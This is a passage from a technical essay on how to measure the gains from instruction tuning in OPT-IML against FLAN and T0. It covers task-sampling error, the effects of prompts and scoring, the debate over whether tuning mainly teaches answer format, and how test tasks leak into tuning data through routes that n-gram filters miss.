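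| Winograd | Coreference | 83.5 | 83.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| PIQA | Common sense | 77.5 | 77.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| StoryCloze | Common sense | 80.3 | 80.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Winogrande | Coreference | 69.7 | 67.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Question answering | 57.2 | 50.6 | −6.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 59.2 | 66.3 | +7.1 | +6.8 |

The 14 gains at 30 billion parameters add up to 99.6 points, an average of 7.1, which agrees with the published averages. The CommitmentBank and RTE account for 79.2 of those points, or 80%. The median gain is 1.3 points. If we leave out the four largest gains, the other ten add up to exactly zero.

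The CommitmentBank's validation set has just 56 questions, so the published scores of 28.6% and 82.1% correspond to 16 and 46 correct answers. The gain of 53.5 points is therefore 30 more correct answers. The base model scored below chance, so part of the gain probably comes from fixing a bad match between model and prompt.

The larger model's gains are more evenly spread. Entailment accounts for about half of the total, and the median gain is 1.9 points, still well below the average of 6.8.

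Another surprise is that the gains were larger on cross-task tests than on cross-dataset tests. BoolQ, OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC are cross-dataset tests, so OPT-IML had been trained on similar tasks. Their average gain was roughly zero for the smaller model and 5.4 points for the larger. The five entailment and coreference datasets are cross-task tests, and their average gains were 18.2 and 13.8 points. The smaller base model scored close to chance, or below it, on the three datasets that gained most, so it had a lot of room to improve. The gains are therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar tasks are easier to improve on, and the size of a gain is a poor guide to how far a model has generalised.

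A single dataset can also pull an average down. The 30-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.4 points on 12 tasks from the T0 evaluation. Its accuracy on one of them, a test about stereotypes called CrowS-Pairs, fell from 85.5% to 22.3%. Without that task, the average gain would be 9.4 points.

### How much the average depends on the choice of tasks

The average gain might have been different if Iyer and colleagues had picked 14 other datasets that were just as reasonable. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which estimates how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE (2026)*, a coding benchmark, uses intervals based on the same kind of variation for its public leaderboard.

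Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends computing the standard error from the differences between their scores, since some questions are hard for both. The same formula works with tasks in place of questions:

SE = √( Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here d_i is the gain on task i, d̄ is the average gain and n is the number of tasks. For the smaller model, the squared deviations sum to about 3,110. Dividing by 14 × 13 gives 17.1, and the square root of that is the standard error, 4.1 points. For the larger model, the standard error is 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, runs from −1.0 to 15.2 points for the smaller model and from 1.8 to 11.7 for the larger.

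Given these intervals, the 7-point average is a very rough guide to the gain on other datasets, and we can't rule out an average gain of zero for the smaller model. The intervals don't cast doubt on the gains for these particular datasets.

Longer tests would not make the average gain much more certain. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)*, more data on each task makes that task's score more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. For example, the CommitmentBank has 56 questions, so the standard error of its gain is about 8 points if we treat the two models' scores as independent. But the CommitmentBank counts for only a fourteenth of the average, so this error adds little to the overall uncertainty, and adding a thousand questions to it would reduce that uncertainty far less than adding ten new kinds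 of task.

The true uncertainty is larger than 4.1 points because the formula wrongly assumes that the tasks are independent. If tuning makes a model better at entailment, or merely teaches it to answer such questions in the right form, its scores on CommitmentBank and RTE will rise together, so the two datasets provide less information than two unrelated ones would. A different selection of tasks might contain four entailment datasets or none, which would change the average a great deal.

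Miller also gives a formula for related questions, which adds up the deviations within each group c before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄) )² )

The gains on the CommitmentBank and RTE are 46.4 and 18.6 points above the average. These deviations contribute about 2,500 to the sum if they are squared separately, and about 4,200 if they are added first and then squared. Grouping the 14 tasks by the kinds in the table raises the standard error to 5.5 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger. A different grouping would give somewhat different figures, and with only five groups the formula tends to underestimate the standard error.

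The correction can be much larger. It triples the standard error in one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice (2026)*, a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, warns that intervals that ignore the similarity between tasks greatly understate the uncertainty.

Iyer and colleagues took the tasks from OPT's evaluation, but all of these calculations also treat them as a random sample, so the intervals are best taken as an illustration.

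By other standards the result holds up reasonably well. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three simple checks on claims that one model is better than another, and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models on ten leaderboards failed at least one. The smaller OPT-IML passes all three:

- Its average gain is 0.46 times the standard deviation of the gains, above Oh's threshold of 0.2.
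- It beats OPT on 9 of 14 tasks, or 64%, just above the threshold of 60%.
- It takes the removal of four tasks, or 29%, to wipe out its lead, and the threshold is 20%.

The larger model passes by a wider margin, with 11 wins out of 14. OPT-IML did better than OPT on these tests overall, but the results don't justify expecting a gain of about 7 points on a new task.

### The gap with solved examples in the prompt

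Iyer and colleagues ran the same 14 tests with up to 32 solved examples in the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter base model then averaged 69.9% and OPT-IML 70.3%, so the gap almost disappeared. The examples raised the base model's score by 8.5 points, slightly more than instruction tuning had raised it without examples.

The CommitmentBank distorts these averages too. With examples, the larger OPT-IML scored 53.6% on that dataset, while the base model scored 70.0%. Excluding the dataset raises the tuned model's average lead from 0.4 points to 1.7.

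For the smaller models, the published average is 60.5% for the base model and 64.4% for OPT-IML, an improvement that Iyer and colleagues call significant. But the whole gain comes from the CommitmentBank, where the base model scored 5.7% and OPT-IML scored 78.6%. On the other 13 datasets, the base model was ahead by 1.3 points on average. I don't think 5.7% is a fair measure of the base model's ability, since the same model scored 54.0% with five examples in FLAN's templates.

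The gap did not close in every setting. The table shows the average gains from instruction tuning on four sets of tests, calculated from the published averages. The few-shot prompts contained up to 32 examples in the first row and five in the others.

| Tests | 30B, zero-shot | 30B, few-shot | 175B, zero-shot | 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT's 14 tasks | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 15 tasks from FLAN | 21.7 | 15.2 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
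| 12 tasks from T0's evaluation | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Three categories from Super-NaturalInstructions | 15.6 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 7.8 |

Examples made a large difference in the first and last rows, a moderate one in the second and none in the third. The first row allows more examples than the others, and earlier researchers had refined its prompts to suit base models. Both differences could favour the base model, and the published results can't separate their effects. Scores can also change erratically with the number of examples. On the Super-NaturalInstructions tests, the smaller base model scored 32.3 with no examples, 2.0 with two and 44.8 with five.

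Across the 15 FLAN tasks, FLAN led its base model, LaMDA-PT, by about 10 points with or without examples. On one version of TriviaQA, however, LaMDA-PT scored 18.4% zero-shot and 55.1% with ten examples, while FLAN scored 55.0% zero-shot. The base model evidently had the facts already, and tuning helped it no more than ten examples did.

### Why OPT-IML, FLAN and T0 are hard to compare

On the 15 FLAN tasks, the larger OPT-IML model averaged 65.7% zero-shot and FLAN averaged 62.3%. Iyer and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to OPT-IML's much larger collection of tuning tasks. OPT-IML's base model, OPT, has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 180 billion unique tokens, while FLAN's, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters and a pretraining corpus of about 2.5 trillion tokens. Four of the 15 tasks also test cross-dataset generalization for OPT-IML but cross-task generalization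 for FLAN, and FLAN's scores come from several separately tuned models.

The easier split doesn't seem to explain OPT-IML's lead, since it is ahead by less than a point on average on those four tests. Its largest lead is on SNLI, where it scores 63.9% to FLAN's 43.0%. If e-SNLI remained in OPT-IML's tuning data, that lead may come from training on nearly the same task. FLAN is ahead on both coreference datasets.

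OPT-IML gained 25.1 points on these tasks and FLAN gained 9.8. Comparing gains instead of final scores would remove some of the differences between base models, but these baselines were measured with different prompts. OPT was tested with FLAN's instruction templates, and LaMDA-PT with prompts written for GPT-3. On the easier part of ARC, OPT scores 39.4% with FLAN's templates and 67.0% with its developers' own prompts, so much of OPT-IML's larger gain may reflect a weaker baseline.

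The comparison with T0 has similar problems. T0, with only 11 billion parameters, averaged 53.8 zero-shot on the 12 tasks from its own evaluation, compared with 53.2 for the larger OPT-IML. With five examples, T0 fell to 47.8 and OPT-IML rose to 55.6. T0's base model, T5, was trained on about a trillion tokens and has a different architecture, with one part that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. Any of these differences could matter as much as the choice of tuning tasks.

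To isolate the effect of the tuning data, researchers would have to tune copies of one base model on the FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML collections, hold out the same categories from each, and test all the copies with the same prompts. Iyer and colleagues' experiment on the number of tuning tasks comes closest, because it keeps the base model and the tests fixed, but it compares only samples of different sizes from their own collection.

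## How prompts, answer format and scoring change the measured gain

In StoryCloze, a model chooses between two endings for a story. With the prompt that OPT's developers used, instruction tuning changed the 30-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score from 80.3% to 80.1%. Iyer and colleagues also averaged results over a range of prompts from PromptSource, and on that average the same tuning raised the score from 55.5% to 90.7%. Both comparisons use the same models, tuning data and held-out categories, so even a careful split doesn't determine how large the gain is.

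### One pair of models, several gains

OPT's prompts come from GPT-3, whose developers had refined them for good performance. For StoryCloze, the prompt is essentially the story itself, and the evaluator checks which ending the model assigns a higher probability as a continuation, which is close to what pretraining trains it to do. PromptSource prompts pose a question instead. One for COPA reads "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative" and lists the candidates, so the model has to infer that it should repeat one of them. The base model's 55.5% with PromptSource prompts is barely better than guessing, although its 80.3% with OPT's prompts shows that it can usually tell which ending fits.

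The pattern is the same on the easier ARC questions, where the gain is 1 point under OPT's prompt and 38 points under FLAN's templates. The table gives zero-shot scores for the 30-billion-parameter models, with the base model's score first. The last column is the tuned model's highest score in the row minus the base model's highest.

| Dataset | OPT's prompt | PromptSource average | FLAN average | Highest tuned minus highest base |
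|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 80.3 → 80.1 | 55.5 → 90.7 | – | +10.4 |
| ARC (easy) | 63.9 → 64.9 | – | 34.2 → 72.5 | +8.6 |
| ARC (challenge) | 43.1 → 45.5 | – | 27.4 → 54.4 | +11.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.2 → 50.6 | – | 45.5 → 76.7 | +19.5 |
| Winogrande | 69.7 → 67.8 | 50.2 → 53.4 | 56.2 → 59.9 | −1.9 |
| RTE | 58.1 → 83.8 | 56.4 → 67.8 | 53.0 → 75.4 | +25.7 |

These columns estimate different quantities. Let B(p) and T(p) be the scores of the base and tuned models with prompt p, and let P be a set of prompts.

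- T(p) − B(p), with a prompt p engineered for base models, compares the tuned model with roughly the best that anyone has drawn from the base model. It may undersell the tuned model, since nobody chose p to suit it.
- The average of T(p) − B(p) over P estimates how much tuning helps someone who writes an ordinary prompt and doesn't test alternatives. It mixes skill at the task with robustness to wording.
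- max T(p) − max B(p) gives each model the prompt that suits it best.

The last column of the table only approximates the difference between the two maxima, because the PromptSource and FLAN figures are averages and the best single template would score higher. On StoryCloze, it gives a gain of 10 points, while the other two methods give zero and 35. Wei and colleagues found a similar gain of 12.7 points on StoryCloze, also using a different style of prompt for each model.

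Iyer and colleagues suggest that on tasks like StoryCloze, tuning may help by making the model more robust to the choice of prompt, which reduces the need for prompt engineering. That fits the StoryCloze and ARC results fairly well, but it can't fully explain the gain on RTE, where tuning adds at least 11 points with every set of prompts. On Winogrande, tuning makes little difference with any of them.

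The "ordinary" prompts may also favor the tuned model. PromptSource and FLAN supplied about 65% of OPT-IML's tuning mix, so the model had a lot of practice with prompts in these styles, though on other tasks. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write new instructions for MMLU and 14 BIG-bench tasks, then compared accuracy with these instructions and with suitable ones from the models' own tuning data. All five tuned models did worse overall with the new wordings, by 2 to 6 points. On yes/no tasks, T0++ fell from 66.1% to 54.7%. The loss did not shrink as Flan-T5, a later Google model, grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested no base models, but their results suggest that an average over familiar templates somewhat overstates how much tuning helps users who word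 their requests differently.

### Prompts chosen with labelled examples

People usually find a good prompt by trying several on questions with known answers. The base model scored 80.3% on StoryCloze zero-shot, but that score may depend heavily on labelled examples that GPT-3's developers used when they wrote the prompt.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much it helps to choose the prompt or other settings on a large set of held-out examples. They call this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, where researchers have only the few examples at hand. They tested nine base models on 41 kinds of fact, using sentences to complete such as "The birthplace of Dante was". Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. To choose a prompt without further data, they put four of the examples in the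 prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn.

The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, the method picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. A second selection method, which has the model predict each example from the ones before it, did no better.

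If the same fractions held for StoryCloze, someone with only a few labelled examples would get between 60% and 65% from the 30-billion-parameter OPT, far closer to the PromptSource average than to 80.3%. This extrapolates loosely from a different kind of task, but it suggests that engineered prompts, though a good guide to what a base model can do, poorly predict what a user with a new task will get from it.

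The tuned model also benefits from labelled data, and from much more of it. OPT-IML's training split contains 17.9 million examples from other tasks. Perez and colleagues classify learning from other tasks separately and argue that researchers can't compare it directly with true few-shot learning. Wei and colleagues also used development data to choose FLAN's templates for their headline comparison with GPT-3. Every version of the comparison uses labelled examples, so a paper should at least report how many were used for each model and at what stage.

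### Likelihood scoring and free generation

The scoring method can change the measured gain as much as the prompt does. Iyer and colleagues used free generation for the Super-NaturalInstructions tests. With zero, two and five examples in the prompt, the smaller base model's Rouge-L was 32.3, 2.0 and 44.8, respectively. OPT-IML stayed between 46.9 and 47.9, so the measured gains were 15.6, 45.1 and 2.1 points, respectively.

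It is hard to believe that two examples destroy an ability and three more restore it. The arithmetic of Rouge-L suggests another explanation. The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the output's words that match the reference answer in order, and R is the share of the reference's words that the output contains. Suppose the reference is the single word "yes" and the model writes "yes" followed by 199 other words. Then R is 1, P is 1/200 and F is about 1%. The base model's two-shot score on entailment is 0.9. A model that answered every question correctly and then kept writing up to the limit of 256 tokens would score about the same. The published scores don't show what the model actually wrote, so this is only a guess, but a look at twenty outputs would settle it.

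Iyer and colleagues did read the outputs in another case. When they added a small amount of dialogue data to the tuning mix, the zero-shot score on stereotype detection fell from 58.9 to 51.9. The model had become worse at producing the required format, often a single word or a pair of phrases copied from the input, so the lower score does not show that the dialogues made it more biased. Tuning on prompts with solved examples caused a similar failure, which they traced partly to the blank lines between the examples. Changing the separator at test time fixed much of the problem.

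Format failures can also change which of two tuned models scores higher. Kung and Peng compared T0 with a 770-million-parameter T5 that they had tuned on ten examples per task. In free generation, T0 got 34.0% of classification answers exactly right and the small model got 44.3%, but only 65% of T0's replies were valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the valid labels, T0 scored 51.3% and the small model 47.1%.

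Likelihood scoring prevents such failures but has its own problems, especially for tuned models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven tuned models with 12 prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the harder ARC questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. This is convincing for averages but less so for single questions, because human annotators found that the answer was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. The wording still mattered for the rest. Using a judge also doesn't help when a base model never gives an answer.

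The measured gain also depends on the program that checks the answers. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used two automatic graders on the same kind of mathematics test, where a grader can reject a correct answer because of its typesetting. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one grader and 0.8 points below with the other. For the much larger Kimi-K2, the gain was +0.4 points with one grader and −0.4 with the other.

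A score of exactly zero is especially suspect, because a model that gives usable answers would normally get a few right by luck. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of knowledge about population statistics, found that tuned models matched or beat their base models in every model family, and that scores on a number of tasks rose from zero. Some of the base models may have known nothing relevant, but their zeros suggest that they also failed to give usable answers.

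### The case that tuning mainly teaches the format

If format and wording can change the gain this much, perhaps they are most of what a model learns from tuning. Kung and Peng's experiments with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, strongly support this. The model got 4.4% of classification answers exactly right before tuning, 59.2% after tuning with full task definitions, and 56.6% after tuning with definitions cut down to a list of labels. Tuning with the shortened definitions therefore produced about 95% of the gain from tuning with the full ones.

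They also tuned the small T5 model with prompts whose solved example had a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, it did nearly as well as a model tuned with correct answers. Sun and colleagues report a similar result at test time, which is hard to describe as following instructions. On seven BIG-bench datasets, an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for a different task than with a correct but unfamiliar one, as long as both called for the same answer format.

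On this view, the base model already has the skill and tuning teaches it a convention for replying, which should take little data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. The format account therefore explains the early part of the gain better than the rest.

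### The case that tuned models use the instructions

Kung and Peng left two solved examples in the prompt when they shortened the definitions, and so did Yin and colleagues. A model can often work out the task from two examples, so these results show that a definition adds little to examples. They are much weaker evidence about prompts that contain only an instruction. Wei and colleagues' test without instructions came closer to that situation, and the loss was large, even if the change of format explains part of it.

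Yin and colleagues found that definitions mattered more for larger models, even with the examples in place. They retrained three models with and without the definitions and tested them on 76 tasks set aside from the training collection, using Rouge-L to score the results.

| Model | Examples only | Shuffled definition | Category, domain and labels | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 400 million parameters | 38.6 | 39.7 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
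| T5, 770 million | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 47.6 |
| T5, 3 billion | 44.3 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

A trivial baseline that guesses a label or copies the input scores 39.2, so BART learned almost nothing. The full definition adds 9.4 points to the largest model's score, and shuffling its words removes more than half of that gain. A short list of the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels works about as well as the full definition, so the model evidently needs the information but has little need for full sentences.

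Explanations of the labels matter as well as the list of labels. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, deleting the list made no difference, but deleting the explanations lowered performance by 13 points. A model that had only learned which answers are valid would not benefit from the explanations, so this is probably the best evidence in these studies that tuned models use the content of instructions. The main limitation is that Yin and colleagues took the test tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, so similar tasks probably remained in training.

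The kind of tuning data may matter too. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA tuned on varied, free-form requests. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions from its prompts on generation tasks, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

OPT-IML's gain on RTE is also evidence that instruction tuning teaches more than answer format, since invalid replies can't explain a difference under likelihood scoring. Practice on related tasks such as paraphrase might explain the gain, so the result doesn't prove that the model follows instructions.

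The two accounts are compatible. The smallest models seem to learn little beyond the format, while a 3-billion-parameter model already uses the content of the instruction. Neither Kung and Peng nor Yin and colleagues tested a model close to the size of OPT-IML. A cleaner test would keep the text and answer options fixed and vary only the instruction, so that the right answer changes with it and knowing the format doesn't help.

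### Tuned models against base models with examples

Solved examples in the prompt give a base model the answer format and an idea of the task without further training. A tuned model that only matches a base model prompted this way is just more convenient to use, while a higher score may reflect some further gain.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, made this comparison with three base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they tuned on 20,000 examples from 37 FLAN datasets. In most tests, they matched the model's output to the option closest in meaning and counted that as its answer, which reduces the penalty for odd phrasing. The table shows some of their results for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, averaged over three tuning runs.

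| Test | Chance | Base, no examples | Base with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (supervised) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (cross-dataset) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (cross-dataset) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (cross-task) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction (cross-task) | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (cross-task) | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

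On StoryCloze, examples in the prompt help the base model as much as tuning does. The tuned model scores much higher on SNLI, which it was tuned on, and somewhat higher on QNLI, a related dataset. On the cross-task tests, the two models score similarly, and both fail at tracking shuffled objects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning extends what a base model can do only in the direction of the tuning tasks and doesn't create fundamentally new abilities.

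The cross-task results support this, though they cover only a few tasks and fairly small models. The correlation between tuned and base models' scores across tasks, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues emphasise, is weaker evidence. Some tasks are easier than others or have a higher chance level, so the scores of almost any two competent models would correlate. The researchers also did not check whether the models' pretraining text included the test data.

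In another experiment, they tuned a model to write its own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This raised the base model's score on SocialIQA from 36.9% to 54.1%. The tuned model had apparently inferred from the instruction some of what real examples would have shown, which helps explain what tuning adds.

Examples don't always help a base model much. On StoryCloze with PromptSource prompts, five examples raised the 30-billion-parameter OPT's score only from 55.5% to 55.7%. Llama-2 is a later and better model and was scored differently, so the baseline set by a base model with examples varies a good deal.

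Newer comparisons give mixed results. Munjal and colleagues tested 16 models on GSM8K, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. With eight examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3 70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Without examples, the base model solved 90.8% and the tuned model about 58%. They suggest that tuned models depend more on examples. But the base models' attempts each began with a different likely first token, while the tuned models' attempts were ordinary random samples, so the scores are not directly comparable. The tuned model's drop from 91.5% to about 58% also looks more like a problem with format or answer extraction than with mathematics. Base models again did better on medical calculations, but those results need checking because two different 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

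*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a smaller and more believable difference in Qwen-3 models. The base versions were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", which is close to ordinary text prediction, but the tuned versions were clearly better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice required some arithmetic. The "a"/"an" result resembles FLAN's weak results on finishing sentences.

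Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to put prompts, examples and tuning on one scale. The hypothesis in their title, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, as

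C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. The program includes anything added to the model, whether a prompt, training data or changed parameters. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance, but getting the best performance from a pretrained-only model typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (instruction tuning and any later stages), much shorter programs reached the same level.

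So the ability may be present in the base model and still take a long program to reach. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, and the reported figures are upper bounds, so a shorter program for the base model may exist. The reported lengths also cover only the finished program, not the search for it. OPT's StoryCloze prompt therefore adds almost nothing to the length, however many labelled examples it took to find.

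## How test tasks enter instruction data, and how overlap is searched for

MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions, is public, so anyone can turn parts of it into instruction tasks. Some of these tasks ended up in Super-NaturalInstructions, the largest of the collections behind OPT-IML. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google researchers removed 44 tasks related to MMLU when they built a successor to FLAN. Tuning a model on those tasks would have helped prepare it for the test, even if its developers had never used MMLU directly.

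Item contamination means that the training data included test examples or close copies of them, which undermines any test score. Task contamination means that the training data included other examples of the tested task. The score still fairly measures how well the model does the task, but task contamination undermines the claim that the task was new to the model.

### The routes

| Route | What it does to the held-out settings |
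|---|---|
| Copied test items | Breaks all three |
| Two datasets built from one source | Weakens cross-dataset and cross-task tests, and breaks all three if the test items themselves recur |
| A benchmark's training split in the tuning data | Turns a cross-dataset or cross-task test into a supervised one |
| The same task under another name | Turns a cross-task test into a cross-dataset one, in effect |
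| Paraphrased or model-written items | Close paraphrases break all three; new items of the same kind break the cross-task setting |
| User logs | Depends on what users typed |

The simplest way for test tasks to enter training data is by being copied. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several ways this happens: web crawlers pick up benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, instruction datasets include benchmark-like questions and answers, and some developers add test items to raise their scores.

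Shared sources are harder to spot because no file is named after the benchmark. The OPT-IML collection's 14 reasoning datasets include WinoWhy, which is about the reasons behind answers to Winograd questions. OPT-IML also uses the Winograd questions as a cross-task test. If WinoWhy stayed in the tuning data, it doesn't seem to have helped, since tuning hardly changed the Winograd scores.

Datasets can also be closely related without sharing any text. In *ZeroPrompt* (2022), Xu, Chen and colleagues tuned Chinese language models on hundreds of tasks from their company's production systems. Of their 286 test tasks, 232 came from the same systems, and all six types of production task appeared in both training and testing. The test tasks include "Return Amount", "Refunding Amount", "Return Commitment" and "Promise for Refunding". Each is a separate dataset, so a rule that excludes only datasets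 the model has seen would allow all four. Xu and colleagues limit their main conclusion, that adding tasks greatly improves zero-shot performance, to cases where the training and test tasks are similar, and say that measuring this similarity is an open problem.

Similar tasks often have different category names in large collections because each collection has its own categories. OPT-IML's tuning prompts include a school arithmetic problem that ends "How many football games did Sam go to in all?" Super-NaturalInstructions classifies it as question answering. GSM8K, a held-out dataset with similar problems, is in the category "reasoning", so searching that category would not have turned up the football problem.

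Iyer and colleagues had the same difficulty with WinoGender, a test of gender bias in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. They used a version that recasts the test as entailment. Coreference and entailment are both held-out categories, and their results table lists every task as held out. But they warn in the accompanying text that WinoGender is not from a held-out category and that other training datasets may have helped. The larger model gained 18.8 points on it, and it isn't clear which of the three settings that gain belongs to.

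A model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce some of its questions when asked to write new ones for an instruction dataset, and the resulting dataset has no recorded link to the benchmark. People can also paste test questions into a chatbot, and a developer who later tunes a model on the logged conversations will unknowingly train on them.

### How Iyer and colleagues searched for overlap

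OPT-IML's developers searched for overlap between individual pairs of tasks. They took each tuning task t and evaluation task u, filled in the prompt templates, and looked for 13-grams, or sequences of 13 consecutive words or tokens, that appeared in both. The score for a pair is

r(t, u) = (examples of u that share at least one 13-gram with t) / (all examples of u)

If r was above 1%, someone read examples from both tasks and judged whether tuning on t would give the model an unfair advantage on u. If so, Iyer and colleagues removed one of the two tasks. They kept both if the tasks shared only a broad source, such as Wikipedia, and had unrelated answers. They applied the same procedure to the cross-dataset tests, where tasks are expected to be somewhat similar but not to share data.

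About 14,000 pairs exceeded the threshold and needed review. That is roughly 7% of the approximately 188,000 pairs formed by the 1,545 tuning tasks and 122 evaluation tasks in the final split. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 230 hours. Many of the matches were probably harmless, because the search covered the filled-in prompts and two tasks can share 13 words of instructions without sharing any data. Iyer and colleagues don't report how many pairs they judged to be unfair.

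Manual review is the best part of this procedure, since a person can recognise that a question-rewriting task reveals the answers to a question-answering task. The 1% threshold for triggering a review is less satisfactory. The CommitmentBank has 56 questions, so one match is 1.8% of the test and triggers a review. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a tuning task could contain 13 of them and stay below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to each pair of tasks separately, ten tuning tasks with 13 different GSM8K problems each would expose the model to almost 10% of the test without triggering a review.

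The exception for broad sources is reasonable for reading comprehension, where the prompt includes the passage anyway, but more doubtful for tests of knowledge. One of OPT-IML's tuning prompts gives a passage about Beyoncé and asks when she got married, with the date as the target. A model tuned on this prompt may remember the date and use it to answer a differently worded question without the passage.

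### A paraphrase that passes the filter

Suppose a test contains this problem:

*A shop sells pencils in packs of 12. Maria buys 5 packs and gives 18 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?*

A 26-word passage contains 14 overlapping sequences of 13 words. Changing its 13th and 26th words, for example from "and" to "then" and from "left" to "remaining", breaks all of them. In general, changing every 13th word is enough to get any text past a 13-gram filter, which looks for matching sequences of 13 words.

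A freer paraphrase would be:

*Maria bought five boxes of a dozen pencils each. Her brother took 18 of them. What number remained?*

And here is a different problem of the same kind:

*A baker sells rolls in bags of 8. Tom buys 6 bags and gives 20 rolls to his sister. How many rolls does he have left?*

The table compares each version with the original. The last column is the Jaccard similarity of the 5-grams, which is the number of five-word sequences found in both texts divided by the number found in either.

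| Version | Longest shared run of words | 13-gram match | 5-gram similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 26 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Two words changed | 12 | No | 0.57 |
| Free paraphrase | 2 | No | 0.00 |
| Different problem, same kind | 2 | No | 0.00 |

Matching shorter sequences easily catches the two-word change. But neither measure distinguishes the free paraphrase, which is item contamination, from the baker problem, which is ordinary practice on a similar task. Reddy M and Karmakar also warn that paraphrased questions can get past n-gram filtering.

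An embedding search like the one He and colleagues used compares texts by their vectors, and would probably find the paraphrase. It might also rank the baker problem as very similar, so someone would still have to decide which matches are copies. Lowering the similarity threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a good test of school arithmetic will always resemble good training data for it.

### Tracing where the tasks came from

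Google's removal of the 44 tasks avoids the paraphrase problem, at least for tasks with a known origin, because a task documented as built from MMLU can be removed regardless of its wording. Chanda and colleagues also report that the documentation of the Flan Collection, Google's later and larger set of tuning data, describes the removal of MMLU tasks from its Super-NaturalInstructions component. The method depends on accurate records, so it can't find a question that someone copied without noting the source.

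Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who developed T0, searched the pretraining corpus of its base model, T5, and concluded that it had not leaked data from their held-out tasks. The OPT-IML check instead compared tuning tasks with evaluation tasks. Searching the tuning data matters most when a study measures the gain from instruction tuning, because only the tuned model benefits from test items in that data. Measuring how well a model does on an unfamiliar task requires searching both the tuning data and the pretraining corpus.

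Dates provide another check. Chanda and colleagues point out that the newly written questions in GPQA, a science test from November 2023, cannot have been in T0's training data, which dates from October 2021. This rules out copied questions if the training files have not changed since 2021, but it does not rule out task contamination, because people were writing science questions long before GPQA.

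### OPT-IML-Max

Identifying the exact model matters as much as checking for overlap. OPT-IML-Max has nearly the same name as OPT-IML, but its tuning data includes the evaluation tasks, so ARC and BoolQ, like RTE, are supervised tests for it.

Iyer and colleagues don't say whether they set aside the original validation and test examples of these added tasks, as they did for some of the main models' tuning tasks. OPT-IML-Max may therefore have been tuned on RTE's validation examples, and anyone who tests it on them should check this first.

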